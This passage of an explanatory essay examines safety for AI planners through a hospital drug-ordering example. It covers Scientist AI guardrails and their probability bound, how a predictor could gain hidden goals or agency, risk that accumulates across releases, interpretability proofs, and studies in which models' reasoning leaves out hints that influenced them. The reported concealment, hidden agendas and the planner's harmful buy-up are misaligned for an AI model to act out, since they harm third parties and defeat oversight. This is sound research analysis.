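The predictor only produces numbers. The scaffold controls whether to release them, and may also call tools or other models. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how likely some harmful event H is with and without the release. People have to define H. For the hospital, H might be another hospital going more than ten days without the drug.

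The scaffold compares the two risks in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. If the risk is 2% without the answer and 3% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.42, so a scaffold with α = 0.1 would withhold the answer. For rare events, a rise of 0.1 in log-odds means the risk grows by about a tenth.

This comparison assumes that giving no answer is safe. That assumption is usually reasonable for a question about explosives, but a hospital that gets no forecast during a shortage may be worse off. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

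The same predictor both answers the question and estimates how harmful its answer would be. A predictor that systematically underestimates harm would therefore pass its own check. The safety proof addresses how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

In the proof, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit that people set. The ideal posterior is the judge of how much the log-odds rise. The theorem is

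P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the share in any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

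The proof first shows that, after training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed that limit. But the theorem gives no protection if the product is above 1, and nobody can yet calculate either term for a real network.

#### Why the two terms might be small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause serious harm, it would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

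However, the figure depends almost entirely on that assumption. Suppose one mistaken belief causes all 10,000 errors, such as the belief that a reply is harmless if the user thanks the chatbot for it. A predictor with this belief meets the definition of dangerous even though nothing in it aims at harm, so if 1 predictor in 100 has the belief, the dangerous share is 1 in 100. Neural networks apply what they learn to many cases at once, so their errors often have common causes.

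One reply is that such a predictor would give many wrong answers about safety, and training would correct it because the design requires training to include safety questions. This may well happen, but the simple bound uses the worst band even if the predictor soon leaves it during training. A refined version in the paper's appendix partly solves this problem by weighting each band by how likely the predictor is to be in it. The appendix also includes the caveat that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

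C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous predictors. The training could still make them more common by accident. For example, a training method that favours simple networks might favour one simple false rule over a true rule with many exceptions.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many networks and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

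The status of the main claims is as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if C_bad is finite and training reaches only predictors that were possible at the start | Proved |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
| Enough training brings the predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| Factual questions keep their intended meaning | Argued |
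| The guardrail would keep total risk within the limit if it used the ideal posterior | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues use the two assumed claims in the table to derive a simpler result that needs neither C_bad nor R_shell. As training continues, the system's risk approaches that of a system using the ideal posterior. Readers who doubt the bound can fall back on this result, but it doesn't establish how long training must continue.

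Even the ideal posterior reflects only what the data support. If the records contain no evidence that a large purchase can cause shortages elsewhere, a predictor that reports this posterior exactly may miss the danger.

The 2026 proof is also limited to predictors that developers train from scratch. The short-term plan in 2025 was to fine-tune an existing LLM as a guardrail. That guardrail might work well, but the proof does not cover it because it starts from a model that has already learned to imitate people.

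### How the predictor could still become an agent

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed several ways their own design might acquire agency. For example, if developers trained it for long-term accuracy, making the world more predictable would be a good strategy. They propose training the predictor on a fixed set of data, so that it gains nothing by changing the world.

A hidden goal could also influence answers to questions with impossible conditions. Suppose someone asks how likely a shortage is on Friday if the hospital has exactly 5 vials and exactly 50 vials on Monday. The condition has probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 and any answer fits equally well. The hidden goal could then determine the answer without increasing the training loss. The guardrail should therefore reject questions with contradictory conditions, and also those with extremely improbable conditions if harm could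 result.

The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it would have more trouble pursuing a goal over time. But a question may contain enough clues for a hidden agent to work out its situation. To prevent this, the designers would leave references to the AI out of questions, or use the imagined world mentioned earlier, where the predictor's answers have no effect.

A theory about the world might contain a hidden agenda. The agenda would make the theory longer, and the design gives longer theories less weight at the start. Ten extra bits of instructions divide the weight by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The agenda would probably also make the theory's predictions worse. But if the theory with the agenda explains the data better, a factor of 1,024 is not much protection. Bengio and colleagues still want more research on this danger.

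The most important risk for a planner comes from asking the predictor for plans. Bengio and colleagues warn that picking plans with a high probability of success might work much like maximising a reward, even though nobody trained the predictor with rewards. The hospital would run this risk if it used the predictor as both its proposer and its world model.

In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that people had underestimated how compatible the Scientist AI is with agency, partly because of how he had presented it. His talks had focused on the predictor, which has no goals, but a system built on it can have goals.

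### Where the guarantee stops

Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor in an agentic system. The guarantees also do not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or compute, or the safety of agentic scaffolds. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the guarantees hold when several predictors interact. LawZero (2026) repeated most of these limits when it announced the paper and named agentic extensions as a current research direction.

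Suppose the hospital replaces its world model with a predictor that fully meets the 2026 requirements. The predictor would honestly forecast the shortages that the regional buy-up causes elsewhere, but the search would still choose the buy-up because the score doesn't count those shortages.

A guardrail on the orders might stop this, if H includes shortages at other hospitals. Stopping it by checking only the forecasts would be harder. The planner may request a hundred thousand forecasts to compare plans, and few of them have any effect on their own. To flag the forecast for the buy-up as dangerous, the guardrail would need to account for the search that will use it to pick a plan and the scaffold that will then carry the plan out.

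The designers want any agency to be in the scaffold, where people can read the code and audit its rules. This is an improvement over goals hidden in a network's weights. But the hospital's scaffold and scorer were already readable, and the staff still overlooked what the score left out.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal fails to think through the consequences of success and will run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. The hospital example supports this objection for systems that act on the predictor's answers, but it does not show that the predictor would develop its own goals, which is the failure the 2026 argument addresses. The post also questions, on philosophical grounds, how an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 version partly addresses this concern by treating the predictor's published answers as events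 whose effects the predictor can forecast.

### Many small risks in one deployment

The guardrail's threshold α applies to one release at a time, while the limit in the definition of a dangerous predictor applies to the whole deployment. A system can stay below the first and still exceed the second. Suppose each release raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, which is well below a threshold of 0.1, and the increases add up. If the initial risk is one in a million, the totals are:

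| Releases | Total rise in log-odds | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0003% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 20 | over 99% |

After 1,000 releases, the odds have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the guardrail would not have blocked any release. If it compares each release with the risk already raised by earlier ones, it does not measure the total increase. The hospital's cap on single orders failed for a similar reason.

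The combined increase can differ from the sum of the individual increases. Ten answers that reveal the same fact may do no more harm than one, while three answers that each supply a different step of a dangerous procedure may do more harm together than their sum suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and state that a developer must check or assume that the guardrail is adequate for the whole deployment. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing the total allowance among the releases or keeping a running account.

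Such a budget is sensible but requires very precise forecasts. If the hospital allows a total rise of 0.1 over 1,000 releases, each release is allowed 0.0001. At a risk of one in a million, that is a change in probability of one in ten billion. A guardrail is unlikely to estimate harm that accurately, so the hospital would probably have to limit the number of releases or check complete plans.

### What happens when the predictor improves

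Suppose LawZero releases a more accurate predictor, and the hospital installs it in both the planner and the guardrail. The planner now finds better ways to keep the drug in stock, and the guardrail gets better at recognising harm.

One view is that these improvements balance. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and a shared predictor gives both the same knowledge. Suppose the baseline risk of a long shortage elsewhere is 2%, and the old predictor estimates 2.1% if the hospital buys up the supply. The log-odds rise by only 0.05, so the guardrail allows the plan. The new predictor estimates 60%, a rise of 4.3 in log-odds, so the guardrail blocks it. LawZero goes further and claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

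The balance fails if H leaves out the harm, just as a better world model did harm when the score ignored other hospitals. If H covers only shortages of this drug, the guardrail will approve a plan that delays insulin by tying up the region's delivery vans, no matter how accurately the predictor forecasts the delay.

The search can also make rare guardrail errors likely by generating many plans. Suppose it generates 100 harmful plans that score higher than any safe plan, and the guardrail wrongly passes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is 9.5%. The new predictor cuts the error rate to 1 in 10,000, but is also so fast that the search can generate 10,000 such plans. The chance then rises to 63%, so the planner is more dangerous even though the guardrail is ten times as reliable on each plan.

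Sharing a predictor also gives the planner and the guardrail the same blind spots, like the two LLM copies that relied on one world model. A separate guardrail could catch some of the planner's mistakes, but it might be less capable. Many upgrades leave the predictor unchanged. If the hospital installs a stronger LLM as its proposer, the planner improves while the guardrail stays the same. The proof about the predictor remains valid, but it doesn't show whether the guardrail is still capable enough to check the stronger planner.

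The proof's bound holds at every step of a training run, so training the same network for longer does not require a new theorem. A new network or a larger dataset changes the bands and may change both C_bad and R_shell, so someone would have to argue again that these two quantities are small.

The hospital can make the upgrade safer by installing the new predictor in the guardrail first and leaving the old one in the planner for a few months. The guardrail would then predict more accurately than the planner, and the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes. During those months, supplies would be in stock on fewer days than if the planner had the new predictor too.

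## Whether understanding each part means understanding the whole

The safeguards discussed so far mostly don't depend on knowing how a planner's parts work internally. *Interpretability* researchers try to find out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Even if they fully understood every part of the hospital's planner, the staff might still not know what the planner was going to order.

### Three kinds of understanding

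An inspector could understand a planner in three ways. She might know what a part represents, for instance that certain numbers inside the world model rise and fall with the wholesaler's stock. She might be able to predict a part's output, such as the world model's forecast for a particular ordering plan. Or she might be able to predict what the assembled planner will do on Monday.

Suppose the inspector knows what the world model represents and can predict its forecast for any plan to within a day. She also understands the scorer's one-line formula and knows that the search keeps the plan with the highest score. To predict which plan it will keep, she still has to score perhaps 100,000 candidates, which at one minute each would take her about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks.

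Experts know the simple rules of Go perfectly, but live commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in an important match for a mistake. The move proved pivotal to its victory, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recount in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. The parallel with a planner whose parts are all understood is imperfect, because the commentators understood the rules and the goal but not AlphaGo's neural network.

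The search also makes small gaps in the inspector's knowledge matter more, as it does with rare errors in a scorer or guardrail. If the world model predicts far more days in stock than she expects for only 100 of the 100,000 plans, the search may well choose one of them.

People can sometimes predict what a whole system will do without understanding its parts. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, and the hospital's staff can predict that their shelves will be nearly full. These predictions cover only what each program optimises, so the staff cannot use them to work out how many days other hospitals will go without the drug.

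### How much a short proof has to explain

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how far understanding the parts of a small network helps to guarantee how the whole network performs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, very simple versions of the kind of network that most LLMs use, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks gave the right answer 99.92% of the time.

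The researchers took one network apart and found a simple method. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The same explanation fitted all 151 networks.

They then used the explanation to prove that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy. One proof needs no explanation, because it runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid checking most inputs separately, and assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained. The averages for three kinds of proof were:

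| Proof | Use of the explanation | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | None | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check selected inputs | Some | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check groups of inputs together | Most | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were equally accurate in all three rows, and only the proofs differed. Across 102 proof methods, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding and usually guaranteed less. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee was stronger when the simplified explanation was closer to what the network did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes the method as a way to test explanations of neural networks for accuracy and simplicity.

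#### Small errors that compound

The most important result for a planner concerns errors too small to matter on their own. The network computes where to direct its attention by multiplying several matrices, which are tables of numbers. Gross and colleagues could replace each matrix with a much simpler approximation. The small errors this introduced did not build up during multiplication, but the researchers could not explain why, so their proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The proof's limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

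Small errors about the parts can compound into a large error about the whole. Suppose a calculation multiplies 20 numbers, and our explanation gets each one wrong by 10%. If every error is upwards, our result is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times the true value. If each error is upwards or downwards at random, the typical error in the result is only about 47%. Someone who has studied the 20 numbers one at a time can't tell which case applies.

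Gross and colleagues suggest that future proofs could assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. This might work well for a network that receives ordinary inputs, but it suits a planner less because the optimizer's curse leads the search to plans with atypical errors.

These networks are far simpler than any useful proposer, and better methods might reduce the problem. But the pieces in this experiment all belonged to one network, and the researchers could read every number in it. A hospital that buys its LLM from one company and its world model from another would presumably find it harder to work out how the two models' errors combine.

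The experiment is more encouraging about replacing a part. Each proof consists of a general argument, which holds for any network of the same design, and a calculation that uses one network's numbers. A developer who retrains the network can keep the argument and quickly repeat the calculation. A network with a different design would need a new argument.

### Beliefs and plans in plain language

Developers can also make the messages between networks readable without making the networks themselves interpretable. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this approach *open agency*, which roughly means building more transparent agents out of opaque components.

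The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that understanding each part means understanding the whole in the case of *language agents*. A language agent consists of an LLM and files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The philosophers' main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each agent starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals. A program adds the agent's experiences to its memory and passes the important ones to an LLM, which writes a plan for the next day. Someone who wants to know why an agent went to the shop can read its files.

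They point out that people are also hard to understand at the level of neurons, yet we explain each other's behaviour by giving reasons. Under the law, hiring discrimination is detected partly by asking employers for their reasons. The argument doesn't require language agents to have real beliefs, as long as they behave as if they did.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think written goals help prevent a common training error. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as well as open chests. A language agent could have "open chests" written down as its goal and treat keys as a means. Starting from an estimate of about 10% for the risk that people catastrophically lose control of human-level AI once it exists, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think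 language agents should reduce that risk by roughly a factor of ten.

A planner like this would have given the hospital's pharmacist a better chance of noticing the buy-up. She could have read "The wholesaler will soon ration the drug, so buy the region's supply this week" instead of a list of dates and quantities. But this helps only if the sentences in the files actually determine the LLM's behaviour. An online commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raises a related worry about the LLM that processes all the files. When Christiano worked on amplification, he worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed demanding defences, but the commenter sees no similar discussion for language agents.

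#### Pointing the search at a better goal

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, would use interpretability to change a system's goal directly. His essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that a trained network contains a general search that can work towards different targets, and that its internal concepts are similar to the ones people use. Engineers would then find the concept they want the system to pursue and rewire the search to aim at it. This would remove the danger that training had given the system some other goal.

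The hospital's staff can already aim the planner's search by editing the scorer. This did not prevent the buy-up, because they had left other hospitals out of the target. Wentworth accepts that his method doesn't solve the problem of choosing a target. He also expects people would have to write the target in the system's own concepts, so the target could fail if those concepts changed, as the definition of stock did when the hospital replaced the world model. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a system may have only very fuzzy concepts of the things we care about.

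A commenter on Wentworth's essay objects that the result depends mostly on which plans a system generates, whether it considers ten or a million. Another gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on shortcuts for judging who is likely to win. If someone changed the search's goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would no longer help. One reply is that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide wherever the exit is.

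At the hospital, knowledge of delivery times would help the planner with almost any target. But an LLM that has learned to suggest ways to fill one hospital's shelves may rarely suggest sharing the drug. If the staff changed the score to count shortages across the region, the search could only choose the least harmful of the plans the LLM suggested.

#### A world model that people can read

In September 2025, Thane Ruthenis proposed building a powerful, readable world model with no agent attached. *Research Agenda* compares interpreting it to studying a vast computer program while learning new physics from a textbook.

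The proposal relies on compression. A process would look for the shortest complete description of a large body of data, measuring length in a language that people can read, such as Python. The shortest description wouldn't contain repetition, so it should define each useful concept once and build later concepts from earlier ones. A neural network hidden inside the description would make it much longer, because the description would have to include every number in the network.

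Ruthenis hopes to solve the problem in three to five years, though the work is at an early stage. The theory of learning a concept from data is well developed, but there is no formal method yet for recognising a known concept in unfamiliar data. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* says "the map is pretty blank" on how to divide the data into suitable examples.

One commenter doubts that anyone can build a good world model without an agent, because there are endless facts to discover, even about wrinkles in shirts, and something has to care about some of them more than others. Ruthenis replies that people can set these priorities by choosing the data. Another commenter warns that someone could connect the finished model to a system that learns from rewards. Ruthenis hopes to prevent this by sharing the riskier ideas only with trusted people.

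Another difficulty is that an accurate model of the world has to model the agents in it. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible. This could work for a model of biology, but the hospital's forecasts depend on what other buyers do.

If the project succeeded, an inspector could read the hospital's world model line by line and work out any one of its forecasts, but she would still need to run the search to find the plan with the best forecast.

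### How often written reasoning leaves out the reason

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An inspector can rely on this text, or on a language agent's files, only if they include whatever influenced the model.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning had taught models to exploit hints, they disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

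Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Hints written into the questions changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test used a broader definition of disclosure. Judging the same answers a different way raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

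The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but models left out real influences in every version of the test. Disclosure also varied with the type of influence. Young's models disclosed 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion. A supplier's email that persuades an LLM to order too much looks more like the professor's opinion than the stolen key.

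*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without planted hints. Models that reason at length did better but still weren't entirely faithful. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer use planted hints, which would leave hint-based tests with little to measure. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a later informal check, found that most of these tests remain usable.

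According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that some safety experts fear other companies will adopt and extend a technique used in Astra until people cannot read their models' reasoning at all.

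Young cites an argument that a chain of thought may help people catch misbehaviour even if it doesn't reflect everything the model computes. A pharmacist learns something important if the hospital's LLM writes that it wants to buy before the wholesaler notices, but much less if it writes nothing suspicious.

### When a message means something different to the next part

A message between two parts can have a clear meaning to people, but the part that receives it may use it in a different way. This interface problem can arise even if both parts work well and the sender leaves nothing out.

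Suppose the hospital's LLM writes a weekly note rating the risk of a shortage as low, medium or high, and the scaffold doubles the next order whenever the rating is high. The old LLM rated the risk as high in 5 weeks of the year, while its more cautious replacement does so in 20 weeks. A pharmacist would find each note reasonable, but the planner now doubles its orders four times as often, although nobody has changed the code that reads the notes.

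Replacing the part that reads the notes can have a similar effect. Suppose the hospital gives this job to a second LLM, which responds to "high" by asking the wholesaler for priority over other hospitals. The first LLM still writes the same word for the same reasons, so an inspector who read only the notes would see no change.

A part may also respond to something that people ignore, such as the order of a list. In one of Young's tests, the only hint was that a wrong answer had been moved to the top of the list of options. The models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 attempts, or about 3%. The effect is small, and some switches may have been chance. But if a learned scorer slightly favours the plan at the top of a list, a search that also tries different orders will tend to use this preference to raise the score.

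Information can also be lost between one part and the next. Young searched for keywords connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. The keyword search is approximate. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they know, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have no room for reasons.

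Either way, it matters which text the scaffold passes on. If the hospital's guardrail receives only the final plan, it may miss the supplier's email that prompted the plan, even though the LLM mentioned the email in its reasoning. A developer could pass on the reasoning too, but a bad argument in it might then mislead the guardrail.

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Been Kim warns against pretending that machines' concepts are the same as ours. In a planner with several learned parts, the parts may also have different concepts from one another.

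### What to check again after a swap

Some earlier findings about a part remain true when another part changes. If an inspector has shown which numbers in the world model represent the wholesaler's stock, a new proposer does not alter this. But her predictions of its forecasts, like the error bound in a whole-system verifier, need testing again on the new proposer's plans. The main checks for each change are:

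| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New proposer | How often its reasoning discloses what influenced it, and how the other parts respond to its plans |
| New world model | What its internal numbers represent, and whether the scorer still uses the right ones |
| New scorer | Whether it responds to a plan's wording or position as well as its predicted results |
| More search | Whether predictions about the parts still hold for the plans that now score best |
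| New connection or memory | How each part responds to messages it did not receive before |

The hospital can't assume that a newer LLM from the same company will be as easy to monitor as the old one. In Young's study, the disclosure rate for hints that influenced the model was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Size was not a useful guide either, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

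A developer can check the connections between parts by giving the receiving part messages from both the old and the new sender, then repeating the test with the same content reworded and reordered. If a plan's score changes when its content hasn't, the scorer is responding to something that people reading the plans would probably miss.

Every change in the table also needs a test of the whole planner. The hospital could run the old and new versions on the same 200 weeks from its records, with neither connected to the ordering system, and have a pharmacist read the plans that differ. This tests what the planner will do, so she doesn't have to predict the result of the search.

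The test can still miss rare failures. If the new planner makes a harmful choice in 1 week out of 500, a random sample of 200 weeks has about a 67% chance of including no such week. The hospital would do better to add severe shortages to the test, including some worse than any in its records, because that is when buying up the region's supply scores best.
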